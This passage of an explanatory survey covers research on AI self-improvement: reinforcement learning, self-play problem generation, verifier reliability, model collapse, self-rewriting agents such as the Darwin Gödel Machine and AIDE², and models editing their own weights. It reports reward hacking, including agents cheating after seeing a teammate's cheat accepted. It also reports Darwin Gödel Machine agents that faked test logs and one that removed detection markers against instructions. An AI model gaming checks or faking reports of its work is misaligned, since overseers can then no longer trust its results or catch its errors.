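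In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning took a model from linking two problems to linking three to five, but only if earlier training had included some two-problem chains. Without those examples, the model gained nothing, even though it had every individual skill. *Select and Improve* notes that this result conflicts with another experiment, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had.

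Larger models show the same benefit from practice on short chains. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked maths problems and tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights reached 69.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 40.3 per cent after reinforcement learning on single problems. A model with 30 billion weights reached 78.4 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent.

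*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies how models combine steps in Countdown, the number game from the earlier tree-search experiment. Trained models could handle more numbers than they had practised with and build expressions with unfamiliar structures. They learned expressions with two similar halves, such as (a + b) × (c + d), before long nested ones, and still struggled with some kinds of nesting. So the models were reusing parts of solutions, but how the parts fitted together affected what they could learn.

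These results support a limited version of the optimistic view. Reinforcement learning can extend a method of combining skills to longer problems, but it invents such methods much less reliably.

### What the 2026 experiments add

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) took the idea of practising just beyond a model's current ability and applied it to ordinary maths tests. Each round, they gave the model 256 attempts at every training problem to find those it could barely solve or just failed to solve. They picked 20 of these, trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions, and then used GRPO on a wider set of suitably difficult problems. They began the next round by testing the improved model again.

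After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base models, averaged over five models and three tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. These are the kinds of maths tests on which Yue and colleagues saw no lasting advantage, so progress is possible even on material covered heavily in pre-training. But the worked solutions added outside information, so the result doesn't show that a model can make the same progress alone.

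In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined what ordinary reinforcement learning had changed in the answers a model with 4 billion weights gave to 120 AIME problems. Training raised pass@1 from 10.3 to 19.8 per cent, but with 256 attempts per problem the base model scored 61.6 per cent and the trained one 61.4.

They first tested whether sharpening alone could explain the improvement. They raised the base model's probabilities for whole responses to the fourth power, so a response that was three times as likely as another became 81 times as likely. This helped a little on easier maths but gave no consistent gain on AIME. The method also worked poorly on long answers, so the test isn't conclusive. Still, it suggests that the model learned something from the verifier that wasn't already in its own probabilities.

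They then let the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's first choice of token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4 per cent of the tokens and recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain in pass@1. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35 per cent of the gain. But automatically inserting "Wait", a word the trained model often used before checking its work, cut accuracy by more than half. The trained model had learned when to reconsider, and a simple rule couldn't reproduce that.

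With 256 attempts, this mixture of the two models solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, about 6 points more than either model alone. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model could be chance. The mixture also runs two models at every step, so the comparison doesn't hold compute equal. Still, the result shows that the trained model's choices can raise accuracy while the answers keep much of the base model's variety. Zhang, Lu and colleagues say their results don't prove that a loss of variety caused the trained model's low pass@256, or that reinforcement learning created lines of reasoning the base model could never produce.

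The experiments suggest that most of the conflict comes from the choice of tasks. Training tends to reduce the compute needed to use old abilities when the base model has already seen many similar problems. It can add new abilities when the problems are slightly too hard for the model and the training rewards partial progress. The length of training matters less than it first appears. Sun and colleagues needed hundreds of steps to reach their breakthrough, but in Yue and colleagues' experiment pass@256 kept falling as training continued.

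### Do the gains stop after two or three rounds?

In 2024, the writer Gwern Branwen claimed that training language models on their own improved outputs stops helping after two or three rounds, unlike AlphaZero's self-play. Branwen argued that the model learns to produce the answers it already rates highest, and then has no way to identify better ones. In Go, by contrast, computation supplies new information because the rules determine the result of every game the program plays.

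The claim has held up well for models that grade themselves. Song and colleagues measured almost exactly this stall later the same year. As the previous section described, RISE collapsed within 60 steps when Li and colleagues removed the phase that checked answers.

Branwen's claim has failed as a general claim about language models. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved over a long series of small updates because an outside program checked its answers. Sun and colleagues' model made its main advance after hundreds of updates, and Cai and colleagues' third round still started with fresh problems at the edge of the model's ability. A small update isn't comparable to a full round of retraining, so the raw counts are not very informative. Continued improvement depends on whether each round brings in new information from a verifier, a teacher or harder problems. The claim has held up worst in mathematics,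 although Branwen had allowed that theorem proving might be an exception.

Even with a verifier, the gains can slow quickly. In the table above, 82 per cent of the improvement in pass@1 on new problems came in the first third of training. Most of the later improvement was on the training problems.

### What the proofs of autumn 2026 show

By the end of 2026, AI systems had gone well beyond the human record in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, on 20 November. Alpöge found the proof with Claude. The developers of Lean certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

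No person had ever written down such a proof, so Claude can't have copied one from its training data. This rules out the crudest sceptical view, that language models can only repeat what people have already worked out. But the sceptics in the pass@k dispute question whether reinforcement learning adds anything that enough sampling from the base model would not find. A proof that emerges from a long search could come from new knowledge in the weights, an enormous number of attempts, or both. Alpöge also guided the approach, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) describes Claude pulling ahead only "near the finish line".

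Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours. That is about 880,000 agent-hours of search, or a century of work for a single agent. The agents' network may have produced ideas that an earlier network would never have produced, but the result alone can't show this.

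There seems to be no published test that separates the two contributions for any of these proofs. The closest evidence comes from AlphaProof. Its early versions couldn't match the final network's short searches even with vastly more search, so training had added something to the weights that extra computation could not replace in any amount the researchers tried.

A similar test of the 2026 systems would compare what a model can prove before and after reinforcement learning, using the same agents, tools and computing power. Repeating the Riemann work this way would be expensive, and any model trained from now on may have the proof in its training data. A better test would have several saved versions of the same model attempt the same set of unsolved problems of varying difficulty.

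## Where do new training problems and reliable scores come from?

With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem if all 16 of its attempts succeed or all of them fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of getting both successes and failures is 1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶. That is practically certain when p is 0.5, but only 15 per cent when p is 0.99 and 1.6 per cent when p is 0.999 or 0.001. As training continues on a fixed set of problems, more of them become too easy for the model to learn from, while the hardest remain too hard.

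In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights on 3,323 theorems written in Lean. With the best of three ordinary reinforcement-learning methods, the model made about 4 million attempts and left 1,346 of the theorems unproved.

People can write more problems, but Yang and colleagues point out that expert work is expensive and that people may have little to teach a model that already performs as well as they do. A model can also select useful existing material, learn from the results of its own actions, or write its own examples. Only the last two methods can keep producing problems suited to the model as it changes.

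### Rewarding problems of middling difficulty

In board games, self-play supplies an opponent of matching strength. The equivalent for language models is a proposer that writes problems and a solver that attempts them. They may be two models or one model with two sets of instructions.

The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate, p. If the solver tries a problem twice, it learns from comparing the attempts only when exactly one succeeds, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). So p(1 − p) is a natural reward, highest when the solver succeeds half the time and zero when it always or never succeeds. The two best-known systems of 2025 use simpler formulas that are zero at the same points. Absolute Zero uses 1 − p, set to zero when p is 0, and R-Zero uses 1 − 2|p − ½|.

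| Solver's success rate p | p(1 − p) | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero therefore favours the hardest problems that the solver still occasionally gets right, while R-Zero favours those it gets right half the time. In both, the reward for proposing a problem falls as the solver masters it, which pushes the proposer towards harder ones.

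### Absolute Zero: running programs to get the answers

A new problem is no use without a way to check the answer. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used computer programs, because running a program gives the right answer even if the model that wrote it can't predict the result. One model plays both roles. It starts from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and repeats four steps:

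1. The model looks at a few of its earlier tasks and writes a different program, with an input.
2. Python runs the program twice. The system keeps the task only if the program finishes without an error, gives the same output both times and avoids certain risky packages.
3. The model solves three kinds of puzzle based on these programs. It predicts a program's output, finds an input that would produce a given output, or writes a program to fit a set of examples, half of which stay hidden.
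4. Python checks the answers, and training updates the model in both roles.

Training raised a 7-billion-weight coding model's average over coding and maths tests from 40.2 to 50.4 per cent, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Its maths average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent, although the training used only programs. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion weights, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

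The "zero" refers to training problems, since the models had already learned from vast amounts of human text. Other kinds of training may also be able to produce some of the gain. The general-purpose 7-billion-weight model went from 27.5 to 38.4 per cent in maths, but a version given the usual instruction-following training scored 37.0 per cent.

### R-Zero: voting on the answers

Most maths questions have no program that gives the answer when run. In *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the solver's own majority vote takes the place of Python. The proposer and solver start as separate copies of one model, and each round has four steps:

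1. The proposer trains for five steps. It earns most for questions on which half the solver's answers agree with the most common one, and loses reward for writing near-duplicates.
2. It writes 8,000 questions. The solver answers each one ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label.
3. The system keeps a question if between three and seven of the ten answers match the label.
4. The solver trains for 15 steps to give the labelled answers.

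After three rounds, a 4-billion-parameter model's average maths score rose from 42.6 to 49.9 per cent. With questions from an untrained proposer, it rose only to 45.0 per cent, so about two-thirds of the gain depended on training the proposer.

Meanwhile, the labels became less accurate. Huang, Yu and colleagues checked them against GPT-4o's answers and found that 79 per cent were right in the first round, 69 per cent in the second and 63 per cent in the third. A second check, with Google's Gemini, gave 71, 56 and 49 per cent, then 42 per cent in a fourth round, when the maths score fell by 2.6 points. This decline follows from the design, because the proposer gets the highest reward for questions that split the solver's answers, and the solver's majority answer is least reliable on those questions.

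Wrong labels don't fully explain the decline. A model with 0.6 billion weights started getting worse after the first round, when 71 per cent of its labels were right, while the larger model was still improving when only 49 per cent were right. Huang, Yu and colleagues suspect that training only on self-made data also reduces variety or amplifies a model's biases. When they used one model for both roles, its labels were less accurate in every round than with separate models, and its scores peaked after the first round.

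### Giving the proposer a target

The strongest successors in 2026 reward the proposer for useful problems as well as difficult ones. In Bailey and colleagues' system, the proposer sees a theorem that the solver hasn't yet proved and writes an easier, related one. A third copy of the model, called the guide, scores the new problem for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by a difficulty reward. Lean checks the proofs.

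After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-weight solver had proved more of the 3,323 theorems than a 671-billion-weight model from the same family could prove with four attempts at each. But the solver had used 6.3 million attempts, or about 1,900 per theorem, counting those on practice problems. The result shows that self-play can keep making progress for a long time, but it is weak evidence of how the two models compare on a single attempt. A more informative result is that, with further training, the solver proved almost 10 per cent of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning had left unproved.

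Bailey and colleagues also removed parts of the system to test which mattered. Without target theorems or a guide, the proposer still wrote many difficult problems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. With targets but no guide, more than 80 per cent of the new problems eventually ended in several alternatives joined by "or", and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The solver could prove many of these problems but learned little from them. Even so, removing the guide lowered the estimated long-run share of theorems proved only from 67.1 to 65.5 per cent, so the targets seem to matter more than the guide. A proposer that never trained, like the one AlphaProof uses for its variants, ran out of useful problems as the solver mastered the kinds it wrote.

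*CompassPlay* (2026) estimates how useful a proposed problem is from how training on it would change the solver's weights. It compares this change with the one a set of reference problems would produce, and rewards the proposer more when the two point in the same direction. This avoids a full training run for every candidate problem, but in coding, the reference problems and their solutions come from an outside source.

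*Explorer-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to long tasks, such as operating simulated apps, and gives partial credit for subtasks. The subtasks cut the share of attempts that earned nothing from 39 per cent to about 22 per cent. A 30-billion-weight model trained this way and then on human-written tasks scored 6.6 points higher on the app tasks than one trained only on human-written tasks, though it also trained for 200 more steps.

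### Which scores can a loop trust?

Unlike R-Zero's vote, Lean and Python gave these systems a score that doesn't depend on the model's own judgment. Chen and colleagues rank verifiers by reliability, from proof checkers down to a model's assessment of itself.

| Verifier | What a pass tells us | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Every step is valid | The formal statement may not mean what its writer intended |
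| Tests and running code | The program worked in the cases tried | It may fail in other cases |
| Learned judge | The answer resembles answers that people or models preferred | The judge may favour long answers, or answers like its own |
| Self-assessment | The model is confident, or its answers agree | It can be confidently and consistently wrong |

Even the top row needs care. Bailey and colleagues began with 5,000 theorems that software had translated into Lean, and dropped about a third after another model flagged them as impossible to prove because of translation errors.

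Chen and colleagues find that demonstrated gains in the papers they survey follow this order, but they call this "a qualitative pattern" and "not a measured law". Their caution is justified, because gains are also easier to demonstrate where a machine can check them. Of the 45 self-improving systems counted in *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), 31 had worked towards a machine-checkable target and 14 towards an open one.

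The Mirror Loop study, one of the experiments in the survey, tests the bottom row more directly. Models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside information, and the amount that changed per round fell by 55 per cent. A single outside check in the third round caused the models to make larger revisions again. The study measured how much the text changed, not how much it improved.

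### What a small error rate does

A verifier that is nearly always right can still let many wrong answers into the training data. Suppose the model writes 10,000 answers, and the verifier passes every right answer and 5 per cent of the wrong ones.

| Share of answers that are right | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share of kept answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,000 | 50 | 0.6% |
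| 50% | 5,000 | 250 | 4.8% |
| 5% | 500 | 475 | 49% |
| 1% | 100 | 495 | 83% |

Errors therefore enter the training data mainly on the hardest problems, and a proposer that looks for hard problems steers the loop towards these errors. When only 1 per cent of answers are right, the verifier can pass no more than about one in 1,900 wrong answers if they are to stay below 5 per cent of the data.

Consistent flaws in a verifier do more harm to later rounds than random errors. Random errors let through many different wrong answers, so no single one gains much. But suppose a model gives the right answer in 5 per cent of attempts and uses a faulty shortcut in 10 per cent, and the verifier always passes both and rejects everything else. A model that learns to copy the passing answers will use the shortcut two-thirds of the time. In the next round every answer passes, so the verifier can no longer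 correct the mistake.

Self-play adds another way for errors to spread, because a bad problem can influence which problems the proposer writes next. In *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-weight model wrote Python programs and predicted their output, much as in Absolute Zero. The solver's reward was the share of its 16 answers that agreed. A filter was meant to reject programs that failed to run or gave varying outputs, but Pu and colleagues deliberately let some of these programs through.

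| Share of bad programs let through | Accuracy on test programs |
|---|---|
| Before training | about 14% |
| None | 67.4% |
| 5% | 66.8% |
| 20% | 65.1% |
| 40% | 0.4% |

The damage began before it showed in the test scores. When 5 per cent of bad programs got through, the gap between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Pu and colleagues contrast the later collapse with an experiment on a fixed set of problems, where a verifier with an error rate of up to 15 per cent still gave most of the benefit of a perfect one.

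Without any filter, accuracy fell below 1 per cent even when the solver's reward came from the program's real output. The training set had filled with programs whose output could change from run to run or depended on how Python displays a number. In a small artificial language where every program has exactly one output, solvers with the same reward stayed near their starting level. Checking the problems therefore mattered at least as much as checking the answers. But even with strict checking, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's programs qualified as new training tasks late in training, and progress stalled.

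### Reward hacking and drifting judges

The solver that learned to agree with itself and the proposer that strung alternatives together with "or" were both reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what the designers wanted. Sumer Vaid found in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) that, among AI agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

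The risk is greatest in self-rewarding systems, where a model grades the answers it trains on. Because the same weights produce the answers and the scores, their errors tend to match. Chen and colleagues describe research showing that rewards tied to confidence favour the mistakes a model is surest of. Training also changes the model's grading along with its answers, so the standard can drift without any disagreement between the two to reveal it.

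A frozen judge can't drift, but the solver can become too capable for it to score reliably, or learn to exploit it. Earlier work in the survey found that when training optimizes heavily for a learned judge's score, true quality rises at first and then falls.

In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tried to train the judge without using its own verdicts as training labels. They gave it pairs of answers where how each answer was produced indicated which should be better. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer ranks above the proposer's, because only the solver is trained to answer well. In the other, an answer built by splitting the task into parts ranks above the solver's direct answer, an idea borrowed from iterated amplification.

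The second assumption was wrong at first. When Claude Opus 4.8 compared the pairs, the answer built from parts won 21 per cent of the time in the first round, less than half the time until the fourth, and 70 to 80 per cent of the time later. In the first kind of pair, the answer assumed to be better won 88 per cent of the time at first, but this declined to about 66 per cent. Each kind of pair was therefore most reliable when the other was weak.

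With this judge, a 4-billion-weight model improved through all ten rounds, while R-Zero and a related system peaked after two. The model gained 9.5 points on tasks with checkable answers and 11.2 on open-ended ones. With a frozen judge, it made most of the same improvement, finishing 1.7 and 4.4 points lower, but stopped improving after about three rounds. The result is promising for tasks without a proof checker, but the judge started as a model already trained to score answers. Language models also graded the open-ended tests, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce answers that such models score highly.

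Improving a verifier can be slow. *Veritas* (2026) describes an AI system that writes verifiers for agent tasks. In 32 rounds of trying to improve this system, only four changes raised agreement with the official results on held-out tasks. The loop still needed those results to identify improvements.

### Does training on synthetic data cause collapse?

Training on self-made data can also harm a model even when no reward is being gamed. The best-known warning is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), in which Shumailov and colleagues trained each new model on the previous model's output. Rare kinds of content disappeared first, and quality then declined more generally, a process known as model collapse.

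Random sampling alone can start the loss of information between generations of models. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, and a perfect model writes 1,000 new documents, each with the same one-in-1,000 chance of mentioning it. The chance that none of them does is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. If that happens and the next model trains only on those documents, the fact is lost and no later generation can recover it.

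The main reply is that developers can add synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it. If they keep the original 1,000 documents in every round, the fact may become rarer, but it can't disappear from the data. Filtering the synthetic data with an outside verifier also helps, because the verifier adds information that copying doesn't.

By 2026 the dispute had narrowed. Chen and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that a loop degenerates if its share of outside information shrinks towards zero. They conclude that fully closed loops do degrade, but that no practical system has to be fully closed. Nobody has established how much outside information is enough. Chen and colleagues also distinguish model collapse from a narrowing of the problems, in which the proposer comes to generate only the few types that earn a reward. Keeping old human data doesn't necessarily prevent this narrowing,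 because the proposer can still stop producing anything new.

### What checking costs

Good verification also takes a lot of computation. R-Zero's solver writes 80,000 answers in every round just to label and select the questions. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measured how much computation verification takes in AI agents that keep the same weights but revise their notes, skills or scaffold between tasks. In three of the more elaborate methods, testing new and old versions took 75 to 94 per cent of the tokens used for self-improvement.

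They compared these methods with a simple alternative. After every four tasks, the agent looks at any recent failures and revises a single short note to itself, without testing whether the new note helps. Across two models and two sets of tasks, this matched or beat the accuracy of the more elaborate methods while using 66 to 71 per cent fewer tokens in total, on average. On one set of 89 tasks, the note-taking agent solved 78.7 per cent with 215 million tokens. That was one more task than an agent that rewrote its scaffold, which solved 77.5 per cent with 763 million.

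In the scaffold-rewriting method, 53 per cent of the self-improvement cost went on versions that were never used on a later task, so that spending could not pay off. The task sequences were also short, at 15 to 89 tasks, which left few tasks over which to recover the cost. A company that ran an improved agent on a million tasks could spread the cost of testing much further, provided it didn't keep testing new versions after every four tasks.

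## Can an agent improve by rewriting its own program?

An AI agent consists of a language model and a scaffold of ordinary code. An agent that can write software can therefore edit its own scaffold, and several agents have raised their test scores this way. Few researchers have tested whether a rewritten agent is also better at making the next rewrite.

### From proof to trial and error

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described an ideal self-rewriting program in *Gödel Machines* (2003). The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its goal and what it knows about its surroundings. According to Schmidhuber's later summary in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), a proof searcher then generates new programs, each paired with a candidate proof. When it finds a valid proof that switching to a new program would serve the goal better, the machine switches.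 The new program can replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher.

The proof must also show that switching now is better than continuing to search for a different rewrite. Judged by its axioms, the machine therefore never accepts a small gain that would block a larger one.

No practical system works this way, because hardly any useful change to an AI agent comes with a proof that it helps. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which seems certain to help a coding agent but may confuse one whose other parts suit a different way of working. The only way to find out is to try it. Schmidhuber's guarantee also covers only improvements that the machine can prove beneficial.

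Practical systems replace the proof with a test. They propose a change, run the new version on a set of tasks, and keep it if it scores well. This is far easier than a proof, but a high score can be due to chance. If an agent's true success rate is 40 per cent, its score on 50 random tasks will typically be off by about 7 points. If 20 variants with that same success rate each attempt their own 50 tasks, the best will score about 53 per cent on average, although none of them is an improvement. A gain therefore needs to be confirmed on tasks that were not used to choose the winner.

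### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues' system starts with a simple coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. It then produces 80 new variants, each in five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier variants.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
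3. The parent adds the improvement to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well.
5. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few children. For an agent with score α and n working children, the chance of selection is proportional to

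1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Suppose the archive holds three agents. One scores 50 per cent and has four children, while the others score 40 and 20 per cent and have none. Their chances of being picked next are 24, 65 and 11 per cent respectively. The system therefore tends to pick the fairly strong agent with no children, but it never rules out the weakest one.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in six languages. They also ran versions with one part removed or changed.

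| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The latest working agent is always the parent, with no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive mattered most, because the best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents. A system that kept only improvements would have missed it. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison instead always chose the best agent as the parent, hoping that better coding would also improve later self-edits.

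The Polyglot scores in the table come from 50 tasks. On the full benchmark the best agent scored 30.7 per cent, up from 14.2, so the smaller set had exaggerated the gain. The useful changes were practical, such as editing a few lines instead of overwriting a file, or making several attempts and having a model choose the best. Some of the improvement from multiple attempts came from using more compute on each task.

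Some agents also falsely claimed to have run tests and produced fake logs of the results. Zhang and colleagues tried to use the same loop to stop this, with a score that relied on special markers to detect invented tool use. One variant raised its score by removing the markers, against explicit instructions. In the main experiment, o1 had access to the benchmark's hidden tests when it proposed improvements, which might have let answers leak into the agents' code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign of this.

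### AIDE²: eight days without human help

The company Weco AI applied the method to an agent that does AI research. Given a program and a score to improve, such as a model's accuracy, the agent writes and tests new versions of the program. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, AIDE², which Weco announced in July 2026. In its inner loop, the research agent works on a set of tasks. In its outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code and keeps the new version if its grade is the best so far.

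Two precautions make the results easier to interpret than those of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Each research agent gets a fixed amount of money per task to cover the model's tokens and running its programs, so a better grade can't come from spending more. The grade also comes from data that the agent doesn't see.

Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites without human help. Seven set a new best, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. AIDE-human, a research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two more complete runs produced two and four accepted rewrites, so the loop works repeatedly, but this run may have been lucky to get seven.

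The final agent, AIDE-85, differs from the first mainly in how it spends its budget. The first agent always built on its best program so far. AIDE-85 divides its effort among five strategies, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on its best program. It also reads a short summary of its earlier attempts instead of the full history. This made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the outside benchmarks, which left more money for further attempts. One addition, a rule meant to avoid choosing lucky results, never changed the agent's choice in the outside tests.

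Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks not used in the run, covering programming contests, machine-learning competitions, research code and weather forecasting. AIDE-85 matched or beat AIDE-human on all four. The weather result is the most persuasive because the run had included nothing similar. AIDE-85 and AIDE-47, an earlier version from step 47, found the same kind of improvement to a forecasting program in all three attempts, while the starting agent and AIDE-human each found a comparable one at most once. But AIDE-47 did better than AIDE-85 on two of the four benchmarks, so the later rewrites didn't help everywhere.

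They also checked for reward hacking on programs for graphics chips by counting how often a program looked fast in isolation but lost its advantage inside a real training run. This happened in 55 per cent of 38 cases for the starting agent, 32 per cent for AIDE-85 and 39 per cent for AIDE-human. The difference between AIDE-85 and AIDE-human is only about three cases.

One accepted change repaired a scoring script that had rejected all of a program's results whenever a single test failed. Srikanth and colleagues note that the agent fixed this flaw instead of exploiting it. But such a repair can raise a grade without making the agent better at research, which is another reason to give more weight to the outside benchmarks.

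AIDE² is less recursive than its name suggests. Each step started from the latest accepted rewrite, but AIDE-human did all the editing. The seven improvements therefore show that an agent built by people can improve another research agent, but not whether the improved agent would be a better editor than AIDE-human.

### How far a scaffold can take a fixed model

The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² changed only the scaffold, not the model that wrote the answers. Suppose a model solves 30 per cent of tasks on one attempt and 55 per cent at least once in 20 attempts. A scaffold that makes 20 attempts and always picks a correct answer when there is one will score 55 per cent, the most that any method of choosing among those attempts can achieve. Better tools and instructions can raise this limit, but only by drawing out abilities the model already has.

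Zhang and colleagues' transfer tests show how much the gain from a new scaffold depends on the model. The Polyglot agent evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, and its new scaffold raised that model's score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same change raised the score only from 32.0 to 33.3 per cent. Replacing o3-mini with Claude in the original scaffold would have raised the score more than 80 rounds of rewriting did. The new scaffold probably made up for weaknesses in o3-mini that Claude didn't have.

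By contrast, the SWE-bench agent's new scaffold raised the score of a later model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent. The simple starting scaffold had left much of the model's ability unused. So the room for improvement can be large, but it shrinks as the scaffold gets better, until someone supplies a new model.

### Models that edit their own weights

In principle, an agent could overcome this limit by changing the model itself. The training loops described earlier use an optimisation algorithm to calculate the new weights. In November 2026, two groups instead had a model write the changes to its weights as a program, without any training.

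In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) describe a method they call self-rewriting. They gave the 27-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5, an open model, tools for reading and changing its own weights, along with its graded answers to maths problems. The model could also run itself up to 20 times to compare edited and unedited versions.

In one session, the model noticed that most of its answers ran out of tokens, but that 96 per cent of the finished ones were correct. It then compared its hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes at each layer, for 20 finished answers and 20 unfinished ones. The difference between the two averages gave a direction, u. The model weakened what the eighth layer wrote along this direction by 5 per cent, by changing two of the layer's weight matrices, W:

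W ← W − 0.05uuᵀW

This raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent. The best edit, from a later series of sessions, reached 63.8 per cent, a gain of 6.6 points. It added 0.5 to a setting that controls how quickly some layers discard earlier text. Fewer answers then ran out of tokens, often because the model no longer repeated one sentence until it reached the limit. The edit therefore seems to have helped by reducing repetition, and there is little evidence that it taught the model any new mathematics.

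Fan and colleagues gave three smaller models the same task. They also copied each model, overwrote part of one weight matrix in the copy with noise, and had the original model repair the copy.

| Model size (weights) | Editing itself | Repairing a damaged copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Made no edit | Made no edit |
| 4 billion | Solved nothing after its edits, then withdrew them | Stayed at 0% |
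| 9 billion | Fell from 47.5% to 0% | Stayed at 0% |
| 27 billion | Rose from 57.2% to 63.8% in its best session | Rose from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% undamaged |

The 4- and 9-billion-weight models added random noise to their own weights and continued even when their tests showed harm. The largest model used its tests to choose the next step. In the damaged copy, it found a weight 1,397 times the typical size and capped the extreme values in that matrix and 19 others. Capping the damaged matrix alone would have restored accuracy to 55.0 per cent, so the other changes lowered it. Even so, the repair raised accuracy from 7.3 to 70.2 per cent on image tasks the model hadn't used. But Fan and colleagues report only one session of each kind for each smaller model, which is weak evidence that the ability appears with size.

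These gains also don't build on one another, because each session began with the original weights and each new edit replaced the previous one. In the series that produced the best edit, the model withdrew its changes in five of the eight sessions. The rising accuracy over those sessions therefore tracks the best attempt so far.

In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) let the edited model write the next edit. In each of five rounds, a 27-billion-weight model wrote eight candidate edits to its own weights. The researchers chose which one to keep by testing them on a hidden set of 500 maths problems, with four answers to each. Accuracy on this set rose by 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0 points. The third gain is two more correct answers out of 2,000, which could easily be chance. The total gain was 2.50 points on the hidden set but only 1.45 on 500 separate test problems, from 76.30 to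 77.75 per cent. Gains normally shrink somewhat on new problems when a loop repeatedly picks the best of eight noisy scores.

### Is the improved agent a better improver?

Researchers can test for compounding by giving the original and improved agents the same third system to improve. Both agents need the same underlying model and budget. If the improved agent repeatedly produces a better result on new tasks, it has become better at improving other systems.

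An agent that scores higher on ordinary tasks may not be better at improving agents, because the two can require different skills. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that an agent could get better at writing poetry without getting better at editing its own code. The skills are closer when the task is programming, but they still differ. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 decides what to improve and the agent only carries out the plan. An agent that scores higher because it makes several attempts at each task hasn't learned to think of better changes.

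The rate of improvement in a single run doesn't show whether the agent is getting better at editing itself. Zhang and Li's gains shrank after the first round, but the edited model may still have been a better editor with fewer easy improvements left to find. Only a comparison of the original and edited models from the same starting point can separate the two effects, and Zhang and Li didn't report one.

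In the Darwin Gödel Machine's control run, the starting agent made every change. The final SWE-bench score was 11 points lower than in the full system, where the improved agents made the changes. Only 32.5 per cent of the control's variants could still edit code, compared with 51.3 per cent in the full system. This suggests that the improved agents were better at modifying code. But each run produced 80 variants regardless of cost, and the full system cost about $22,000, more than twice as much as the control. The agents in the two runs also soon had different code to modify.

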